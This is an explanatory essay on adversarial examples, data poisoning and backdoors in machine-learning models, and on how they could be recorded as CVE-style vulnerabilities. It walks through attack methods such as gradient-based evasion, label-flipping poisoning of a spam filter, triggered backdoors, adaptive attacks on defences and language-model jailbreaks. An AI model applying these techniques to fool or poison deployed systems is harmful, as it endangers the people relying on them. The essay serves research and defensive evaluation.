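# Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning as Vulnerabilities: Can They Be Described Reproducibly?

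## What are adversarial examples, data poisoning and software vulnerabilities?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the resulting model misbehave. Researchers have studied both for about two decades under the name adversarial machine learning.

When someone finds a flaw in a software product, an organisation routinely gives it an identifier and publishes a description, and the supplier releases a fix. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) saw no clear line of communication between the people who run this process and the researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems. The difficulty is partly social and partly due to the way a model acquires its behaviour.

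### How a classifier learns

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate". Programmers can write the rules by hand, as they do for some mail filters. In machine learning, they instead write a training procedure that finds the rules from examples.

A simple spam filter gives each word a number, called a weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the total, s, into a probability that the message is spam. To set the weights, the developer supplies messages labeled y = 1 for spam and y = 0 for legitimate mail. A loss function measures how far the filter's output is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, so a spam message has a loss of 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which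 is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For this filter, the weight of each word that occurs once in the message changes by −η(p − y), where η is a step size that the developer picks. After many passes through the messages, words common in spam have high weights and words common in ordinary mail have low ones.

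In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli describe this in general form. The classifier is a function f with weights w, the training data D are n pairs of inputs and labels, and training minimises an objective L(D, w). The objective is typically the total loss on the training data plus a regularisation term, which discourages extreme weights so that the classifier also does well on new inputs. A deep network passes its input through many layers of such sums and may have billions of weights, but it is trained in broadly the same way.

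Training produces a model, which is a fixed set of weights together with the architecture, or arrangement of calculations, that uses them. A training run is one execution of the training procedure, with its data, settings, random seed and hardware, and it yields one model. No programmer chose the weight for the word "prize". The code that multiplies and adds can be free of errors while the model still misjudges a message, and the file of weights contains only numbers, none of which looks like a mistake by itself.

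### Attacks at use and attacks in training

Suppose a car has a camera and a classifier that reads road signs. Someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign, in positions worked out beforehand, and the classifier's output changes from "stop" to "speed limit". Drivers still see a stop sign with stickers on it. The altered sign is an adversarial example, and the stickers are the perturbation, the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial one. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can find a good perturbation by computing gradients as in training, but using them to adjust the input instead of the weights.

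Suppose a mail provider retrains the spam filter every week on messages that its users have marked. A spammer opens several hundred accounts, sends them messages that read "claim your prize", and marks every one as legitimate. If the filter currently gives such a message p = 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, a correctly labelled copy raises the weight of "prize" by 0.01, while a mislabelled copy lowers it by 0.09. At first, each false label changes the weight nine times as much as a true one, because the procedure makes its largest corrections where the filter's prediction is furthest from the label. The effect shrinks as p falls, but with enough false labels the filter will let the spammer's ordinary messages through, even though the training code runs exactly as its programmers wrote it.

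Security researchers call the road-sign attack evasion and say it happens at "test time", meaning any use of the finished model. Evasion doesn't change the model's weights, and it causes errors only on inputs the attacker has altered. Poisoning happens during training and changes the weights, so it can cause errors for people who have had no contact with the attacker. An attack can also combine the two. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model, often through poisoned data, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular yellow square on a road sign. To use a backdoor planted this way, the attacker has to alter both the training data and the input.

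Both attacks are older than the current generation of models. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam message could get it past a linear filter like the one above and leave it readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems into those at training time and those at test time. Biggio and co-workers then used gradients to poison support vector machines, a type of classifier, in 2012 and to evade several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, in 2013. The subject became famous after Szegedy and colleagues reported at the end of 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep image-recognition networks fail. Many later papers treat that finding as the start of the field, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.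 Linear spam filters with one weight per word have the same problem, so the depth and obscurity of modern networks cannot be its whole cause.

### How software flaws get recorded

Security staff use "vulnerability" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean an exploitable flaw in a particular product that lets someone violate its security policy. The policy may be written or implicit, and the usual violations are reading data without permission, changing data or results without permission, and stopping a service from working. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define the term similarly and do not mention code. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, uses an older wording that places the flaw in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and describes the fix as typically involving changes to code. Learned weights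 fit the first definition better than the second.

A weakness is a type of mistake, and many vulnerabilities can be instances of the same weakness. For example, writing past the end of a block of memory is a weakness, and the specific place in a program where this happens is a vulnerability. An exploit is an input, program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

A fix removes the vulnerability, usually by patching the code, while a mitigation leaves it in place but reduces the harm, for instance by filtering the inputs that reach the program. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*, guidance from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same distinction but calls a fix "remediation". Spam filtering is an example of mitigation. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that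 extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images, and the spammers then added random noise to their images. Each defence reduced the amount of spam that got through for a time, but spammers could still find ways to disguise their messages.

Three systems with similar names organise the records:

- **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives one publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier, such as CVE-2023-25664, so that everyone who discusses it can be sure of meaning the same flaw. Organisations known as CVE numbering authorities, many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers and publish the records.
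- **CWE** (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of weakness types. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains it and arranges the types in a hierarchy under ten broad headings.
- **CVSS** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates technical severity on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes it.

Spring and colleagues order these by breadth. The narrowest is an instance, such as one server running a vulnerable version. Next is the vulnerability in the product, which has the CVE identifier, and the broadest is the category in CWE. Most daily work uses the middle level. A scanner detects that a web server runs version 2.2.31 of Apache, looks that version up, and reports every CVE identifier attached to it. US government rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities. Agencies usually take "known" to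 mean "in the National Vulnerability Database", which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Scanning and patching can therefore miss a flaw without one, however well researchers understand it. The CVE programme assigned its first identifiers, about 1,500 of them, in 1999, and by August 2020 there were some 140,000.

### One record in detail

Machine-learning software already appears in these lists, because the libraries that train and run models have bugs like any other program. OSV's *CVE-2023-25664* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a heap buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In a heap buffer overflow, a program reserves a block of memory while it runs and then accesses memory past the end of that block. This one occurs in AvgPoolGrad, a function used in training. Average pooling shrinks an image by sliding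 a window across it and keeping the average value at each position, and AvgPoolGrad computes the corresponding gradients.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1951* (2026), a companion entry for the version of TensorFlow that runs on ordinary processors, contains a short script that triggers the flaw. The script specifies an original image of 9 by 78 points and a window that moves 128 points at a time, which leaves room for only one window position. It then passes gradients for a 16 by 16 grid of positions to the function, so the shapes are incompatible.

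Between them, the two entries supply five things, which the table sets beside the CVE Program's requirements.

| Element | In the TensorFlow entries | Under the CVE Program's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A named product | TensorFlow, package tensorflow-cpu | Required |
| Affected versions | Every release before 2.11.1 | Recommended as far as needed to identify the flaw |
| A located defect | The function AvgPoolGrad; weakness types CWE-120 and CWE-122 | Type or cause required; location recommended as far as needed |
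| A trigger that works every time | A script of about 20 lines | Not required |
| A fix that removes the flaw | One change to the code, included in 2.11.1 and 2.12.0 | Fixed versions recommended; an identifier does not depend on a fix |

The rules, in force since 25 August 2026, are looser than the practice because a record can be valid with no trigger and no fix. The five elements make a record useful to particular people. An administrator needs the product and the versions to know whether to act; the version list for tensorflow-cpu has 57 releases and pre-releases. A maintainer needs the location and the trigger to confirm the report, and the trigger again to check that the repair has worked.

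The script shows what "works every time" means for an ordinary bug. It fills the gradients with random numbers and sets no random seed, so each execution uses different values. Evidently the shapes of the gradients matter, not their values. To control the conditions, the script also selects the processor and switches off an optional acceleration library called oneDNN. Whether the program crashes at once may depend on what lies next in memory, but under those conditions the calculation goes out of bounds each time. The flaw has a CVSS severity score of 7.5, for an attack that someone can mount over a network, without an account or help from a user, and that can stop the service but not read or change data. The score includes a rating of "low" for attack complexity, which in that version of CVSS means that an attacker can expect repeatable success.

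Records of ordinary software vulnerabilities have faults too. In July 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-65918* (2026) described a flaw in torchvision, an image library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. A malformed GIF file can make the decoder read beyond its own memory, which can crash the program or expose neighbouring data. The NVD record lists versions "through 0.28.0" as affected, but OSV's *CVE-2026-65918* (2026) lists 0.28.0 as the version with the fix. The contradiction is easy to settle because the OSV entry also identifies the file and the two functions at fault and includes digital fingerprints of their code, which anyone can compare with their own copy.

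Fixes can also be incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a bug in llama.cpp, a program for running language models, that let a crafted model file write at least 528 bytes of an attacker's data past the end of a block of memory. The maintainers had already fixed a similar bug in the same source file but had missed some places. Version b8146 corrected those too.

The existing system can handle all of these cases, as Spring and colleagues observed of an earlier memory error in TensorFlow. In each case, the fault is in code that a person wrote, and every copy of a given release contains the same code. Someone who reports the stickered stop sign can probably name the product, but they cannot point to a faulty function, and the next training run will produce different weights. The question is then which of the five elements still hold when the flaw is in learned behaviour.

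## What must be stated to describe an adversarial example exactly?

Of the five elements in an ordinary record, the trigger is the easiest to supply for an adversarial example. Anyone who has the altered input and the model can run the model on that input and see the wrong answer. Most published findings are broader and concern how often an attacker could make a model fail by altering its inputs in some permitted way. To check such a finding, a reader has to know which alterations are permitted, how the attacker searched for them, and on which inputs.

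### Size, goal and access

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Call the list x, its correct label y, the model f and the perturbation δ. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is a loss like the one in training, ‖δ‖ is a norm, meaning a measure of the perturbation's size, and ε is the largest size allowed. The altered picture must also stay a valid picture, with no value below zero or above full brightness.

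The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in the list. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per picture, each stored as a whole brightness level from 0 to 255. On a scale where full brightness is 1, researchers usually test classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which is eight levels, or an L2 limit of 0.5. The two limits permit different changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers by eight levels satisfies the L-infinity limit but has an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single number by 100 levels has an L2 norm of 0.39, which is within the L2 limit, but is more than twelve times the L-infinity limit. "A small perturbation" is therefore imprecise unless the norm and the limit, ε, are stated. RobustBench, a public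 leaderboard of defended image classifiers, even marks the entries whose developers used 0.031 (7.9 levels) instead of 8/255.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, and a targeted attack only if it gives the class that the attacker chose, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this is why people who propose attacks tend to report targeted results and people who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones. The choice also depends on which errors matter. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because its classes include many breeds of dog and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman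 may not matter much.

The description must also state what access the attacker has. An attacker with full access, often called white-box access, has the weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with query access, often called black-box access, can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, which may be class scores or just the winning class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it with queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

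The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes make up the threat model. Carlini and colleagues say that even researchers with no interest in security should state one, because without it nobody can tell what result would refute a claim of robustness.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method takes one step. The attacker runs the model on x, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each number in the picture, and discards everything except the signs. Numbers with a positive gradient go up by ε and numbers with a negative gradient go down by ε:

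x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The spam filter's formula shows why this can work. Suppose a two-class image classifier adds up 3,072 weighted numbers to get s, and the weights have an average size of 0.05. Moving each number by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers s has a tiny effect, but together these changes lower s by 8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If the classifier started with p = 0.90 for the correct class, it ends with p = 0.07, although no number has moved by more than eight levels out of 255.

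For a linear classifier like this one, a single step is the best possible attack, apart from numbers already near black or full brightness. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that was good at x may be poor a few levels away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each number by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
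3. Pull back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or out of the valid range. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, perhaps 100 or 1,000.

If ε is eight levels and α is two, a pixel value that starts at 100 and is pushed upward at every step goes through 102, 104 and 106 to 108 and stays there. Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds ε.

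Because the start is random, one run can succeed on an image where another fails. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack from new starts can often lower a model's accuracy by a further 10% or more. Other attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, do not fix ε but look for the smallest perturbation that works, so the natural result to report is an average or median distance.

### What a complete description has to fix

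A claim that one altered picture fools one model needs less than a claim about a success rate, as the table shows.

| Item | What to state | Needed to replay one stored example? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file, with its architecture | Yes |
| Preprocessing | Any resizing, cropping, compression or rescaling before the model | Yes |
| Numerical precision | The format of the saved input and of the model's arithmetic | Yes |
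| Input set | Which inputs, how many, and their correct labels | Only the one input and its label |
| Threat model | Norm, ε, goal and access | Only to show that the change was permitted |
| Attack settings | Method, loss, step size, number of steps | No |
| Random starts | How many, and the seed | No |

An exact description must state the numerical precision used, which is easy to overlook. An attack program works with decimal fractions, and it may find that raising one pixel's brightness from 100 to 100.3, with changes of similar size elsewhere, is enough to change the model's output. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so 100.3 is saved as 100. If no change anywhere reaches half a level, the saved file is identical to the original picture, and the adversarial example can't be sent to a product that accepts only image files. A change of 0.6 would round up to a full level, so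 the saved picture would contain a larger perturbation than the one the researcher tested. Researchers can avoid both problems by saving the picture, reloading it, and then testing and publishing that file. Even then, a picture that only just crosses the boundary between two classes may go back across it on a machine that rounds its sums differently.

Rounding can also hinder the search for adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose probability for the correct class is so high that it rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then exactly zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow. Two models that make identical decisions can therefore get very different results in a robustness test: dividing all the class scores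 by a constant left every decision unchanged, but it restored the gradients and let the same attack succeed far more often.

The choice of inputs has a smaller effect, but it can still change the order of closely ranked models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks to save computing time, and its accuracy figures were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's for the same models.

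Some defended models draw random numbers each time they classify, so even a stored input fools them only with some probability. Croce and Hein ran such models five times and reported means and standard deviations. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified unaltered test images 5 to 10% of the time. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who submits the same image 45 times has a 90% chance of causing at least one error, if the attempts are independent. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that designers should avoid randomness whenever they can, partly for this reason and partly because it makes defenses harder to test.

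### Stickers, cameras and success rates

Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign cannot set the exact pixel values the model receives. The camera photographs the sign from changing distances and angles, in sun or rain, and the car's software crops and rescales each frame. So a perturbation computed for one photograph may fail on the next.

Attackers handle this with a method called expectation over transformation. They describe the likely changes as a set of random transformations t, such as rotations, shifts in brightness and blur, and maximise the average loss over all of them:

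maximise E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] over the permitted δ.

At each step, the attack program samples some transformations, computes a gradient for each and uses the average to update the input. Athalye and colleagues used the same technique against defences that randomly transform their input, because a defender's random rotation and a moving camera pose the same mathematical problem.

The resulting pattern works in many views but is not guaranteed to work in any particular one, so the reliability of a physical attack can be stated only as a success rate. For the rate to be meaningful, a report has to give the range of distances, angles and lighting, the number of trials and the rule for counting a success. If stickers fooled the classifier in 80 of 100 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%, and it would apply only to conditions like those of the test. Trials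 at noon would be weak evidence of how well the stickers work under headlights in rain. However, each photograph in which the attack worked is still a stored input that a supplier can replay exactly.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly even after an attack. If PGD finds no adversarial example for a picture, either none exists within ε or PGD missed it. Nobody can check every permitted version of a picture, because there are about 10^3,780 of them if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture may move by up to eight whole levels either way. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low,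 and it drops whenever someone finds a better attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Some passed the image through a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many calculations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

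Each obstacle had a workaround. For example, if a filter cleans the picture without changing it much, the attacker can run the filter normally but compute the gradient as though the filter had returned the picture unchanged. This approximation is crude, but over many steps it leads to adversarial examples. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one in part, and accuracy fell to 0% for four of them. Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues held up best, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly.

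Researchers responded by testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. Tramèr and colleagues then tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them using only known techniques. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the picture changes which signals are kept, and the gradient no longer shows an attacker how to alter the picture. Its developers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. PGD with 400 steps instead of their 40 still found adversarial examples only by luck. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

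Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own. Croce and Hein aimed more modestly for a minimum test that requires no tuning. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They tested 49 published models that use no randomness and got lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

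AutoAttack is now the standard first test on the RobustBench leaderboard, which excludes models that use randomness or an optimisation loop because standard attacks are less reliable on them. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found so far. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model, published in 2024, had 73.71% robust accuracy at the eight-level limit, compared with 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' 2018 model. An ordinary undefended model has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% under attack.

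Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, as the second-placed entry, MeanSparse, shows. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under an attack that works around its non-smooth component. Bunzel (2026) still reports 75.28% in *VanillaBench* and calls MeanSparse the most robust model. Both figures are correct for the attack used, but neither is very informative unless the attack is named. The robust accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All model fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% after 30 restarts of the random search, although its weights had not changed.

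Progress on the benchmark has also been slow. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, none newer than 2024. Bunzel found that they were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than undefended models of the same or similar architecture. On ImageNet, with a limit of four levels, 30 models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy.

Repeating an evaluation can be difficult even when the code is public. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a test for AI agents, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers that described defences and linked to code. After a few hours on each, they could reproduce only 46. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training the model, so the failures do not show that the papers were wrong. An agent running on the best language model they tried in early 2025 broke 21% of the real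 defences, and a different model broke 75% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. Agents that could break defences reliably would weaken Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion about automation and make claims of robustness much easier to test.

### What a guaranteed radius asserts

A certified defence comes with a proof of robustness, rather than only a record of failed attacks. For a particular model and input, it guarantees that no perturbation with a norm smaller than a stated radius R will change the predicted class, whatever method the attacker uses.

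In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins decisively, a small shift of the picture cannot overturn it. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and a winning class with probability at least p, the guaranteed L2 radius is

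R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. With p = 0.80 it is only 0.21. Noise with σ = 0.25 is severe, with a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, and the defender pays for a larger radius with noisier pictures that are harder to classify. Since the defender estimates p from a finite number of copies, the guarantee also carries a small, stated chance of error.

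The certificate does not guarantee that the predicted class is correct, and it covers only one input, one set of weights and one norm. For example, an L2 radius of 0.58 protects against changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 2.7 levels, well below the eight levels allowed in the usual L-infinity test. A sticker or a rotation will normally fall outside the certified radius. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations that people cannot see, and no existing defence combines proof, scale and practical robustness. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes attacks on certified defences, including the Shadow Attack. Such attacks need not contradict the proof, because it does not cover changes larger than the radius R.

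Within those limits, a proof can settle what testing leaves open. One small network on RobustBench has 32.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its developers have proved that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. The true figure lies between the two, which leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures in doubt. Few people would want to use this network, though, because it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

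### The dispute over small perturbations

Almost all of these numbers rest on the assumption that the attacker keeps every change within ε. Gilmer and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2018, and Spring and colleagues object to it from the point of view of people who run computer systems. An attacker who can alter part of a file usually has permission to alter all of it, and so has no reason to stop at eight brightness levels. Spring and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the term "threat model". Machine-learning researchers use it for an assumption they declare, whereas security staff use it for a finding about what attackers can do or have done.

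In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-norm threat model is "highly limited", but defend it as a test that a secure model ought to pass. They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too, although robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic ones. The limit also gives researchers a common problem for comparing methods.

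The defence of small-norm tests holds when the attacker controls the exact numbers in the input, as someone uploading an image file does, because an attacker who may change anything may also make a small change. It is weaker for the road sign, because stickers can make large changes but cannot raise one pixel by three levels and lower its neighbour by five. A model could therefore fail the small-norm test and still resist every printable sticker. Small-norm results are good evidence about how a model behaves and a sound basis for comparing defences. To show that a product has an exploitable vulnerability, someone must also show that an attacker can deliver the altered input and gain something the security policy forbids.

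Researchers have mostly dropped the limit for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made attacks harder to define, search for and evaluate. The limit on images kept the correct answer the same, since a model makes no error by answering "dog" if a picture of a cat has been turned into a picture of a dog. A jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer has prohibited, is a failure whatever the input looks like, so any text is allowed. Without a limit, there is no ε for comparing two attacks. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user has already typed in.

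Success is also harder to measure, because judging whether a reply is harmful is less clear-cut than checking whether a class is wrong. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which can make mistakes and can itself be attacked. A complete description then has to specify the judge and its instructions along with everything in the table. Gradients are also less useful, because text changes in whole words or fragments of words. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automated searches did.

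Some researchers see all this as an unavoidable result of moving from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrations against real products are valuable, but they want scientific work to concentrate on narrower problems with exact definitions. Their most practical complaint, about the first row of the table, is that companies offer many of the most widely used language models only as online services and change the models or their filters without announcement. A researcher who repeats an attack a month later and sees it fail may be unable to tell whether the original report was wrong, the company fixed the flaw, or the service now runs a different model.

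## Does an adversarial example found in one model work in another?

An exact description of an adversarial example specifies one file of weights. Most readers will be running a different model, perhaps another company's model for the same task, and will want to know whether the altered input also causes an error in theirs. If it does, the example transfers. Attackers who cannot get a product's weights can make use of transfer by training or downloading a similar model, called a surrogate, computing the perturbation on it, and submitting the altered input to the product.

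### Three linear models

Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, each multiply the four numbers in an input by four weights and add the results to get a score. A score above zero means the correct class, and all three classify the input correctly. An attacker who has only model A may shift each number by up to 0.21. The gradient of a linear model's score is its weights, so the attacker shifts each number in the direction opposite to the sign of A's weight, lowering the first, third and fourth numbers and raising the second.

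| Model | Weights | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 0.5, 1 | 0.9 | −0.945 | −0.045 (wrong) |
| B | 1, 1, −2, 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.315 | 0.915 (right) |
| C | 1.5, −0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.735 | −0.135 (wrong) |

The absolute values of A's weights add up to 4.5, so the attack lowers A's score by 0.21 × 4.5 = 0.945, just enough to flip A. C's weights differ from A's but have the same signs, so each of the four shifts also lowers C's score, and no other attack within the limit would lower it more. B's second and third weights have the opposite signs from A's. Lowering the third number, which B multiplies by −2, adds 0.42 to B's score and outweighs the other three shifts combined.

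B is no more robust than A, though. The sizes of its weights also add up to 4.5, so an attack computed for B would lower its score by 0.945, easily enough to flip its classification. The attack computed for A failed on B only because it changed the input in the wrong direction for B.

The second model's margin, meaning how far its score is from zero, also matters. If C had started at 0.8, the same shift would have left it at 0.065, still correct. Transfer therefore depends on how closely the two models' weights agree, or their gradients in a deep network, and on how much margin the second model has.

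### The size of the change and the choice of wrong answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained six models: three linear classifiers with different amounts of regularisation, two networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. For each model, they searched for the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify every training image, then tested the altered images on the other five models.

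Pictures made for the larger of the two hidden-layer networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, but only 6.6% in the other direction. Neither network made any errors on pictures with larger random noise, so the specific perturbations caused the failures. Some of the other figures are weaker evidence because they include errors a model makes on unaltered pictures. For example, the most heavily regularised linear model misclassified 21.1% to 24.8% of the pictures made for the three non-linear models, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the original training pictures.

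Szegedy and colleagues then split the training pictures into two halves of 30,000 and trained separate networks on each half. These networks got about 2% of unaltered test pictures wrong. They tested each set of adversarial examples twice, once with the smallest perturbation that worked on the first model and once with that perturbation enlarged. The table gives perturbation sizes as root-mean-square changes per pixel, on a scale where full brightness is 1.

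| Second network, compared with the first | Errors at size 0.06 | Errors at size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same half of the data, different layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| Other half of the data, same layer sizes | 5.9% | 43% |
| The same pair as in the row above, with the roles reversed | 8.2% | 27% |

Changing the training data made more difference here than changing the layer sizes, and the size of the perturbation mattered a lot in every row. The smallest successful perturbation moves an input just past the first model's boundary between two classes. If the second model's boundary is slightly further out, the input doesn't cross it and the attack fails. Szegedy and colleagues also say that adversarial examples can survive a change of initial weights, but they give no table in which only the initial weights differ.

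On large photographs, which are harder to classify than digits, transfer depended on the size of the perturbation. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Their perturbations averaged about 23 brightness levels out of 255, much more than the four or eight levels in robustness benchmarks. For untargeted attacks, 61% to 95% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair of models. With perturbations below two levels, the first model still misclassified the examples, but they did not transfer well.

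Targeted attacks almost never transferred. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues picked a wrong class far in meaning from the right one, and the second model gave that class 0% to 4% of the time. Perturbations computed on one network, VGG-16, made another, ResNet-152, misclassify 78 of the 100 photographs in the untargeted test, but in the targeted test ResNet-152 gave the chosen class for only two. Larger perturbations did not make targeted attacks transfer more often.

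Attacking several models at once can produce targeted examples that work on another model. When the attack program searched for one perturbation that worked on four networks, a fifth gave the chosen class for 11% to 46% of the photographs, depending on which network was left out of the search. The fifth network misclassified at least 94% of untargeted examples made this way, with a smaller average change of about 17 levels. A perturbation that works on four models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

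### Gradients, boundaries and shared directions

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. If so, their weights would point in similar directions, as A's and C's do, and the networks would tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by running one deep network's adversarial examples through two shallow networks. Linear behaviour accounted for a significant share of the errors the networks had in common, but not all of them.

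Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put the lesson of the linear example into a formula. If the attacker moves a distance ε, in the L2 norm, along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the linear models, the cosine is 0.93 between A and C and 0.08 between A and B. An L2 attack on A with the same length as the earlier shift (0.42) would lower C's score by 0.76 and B's by 0.08. The earlier shift raised B's score, so even the choice of norm can alter what happens to a second model.

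Demontis and colleagues add a third predictor, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies with the sample of data used to train it. If the loss varies a lot, the attack is likely to produce an example that works only against that surrogate.

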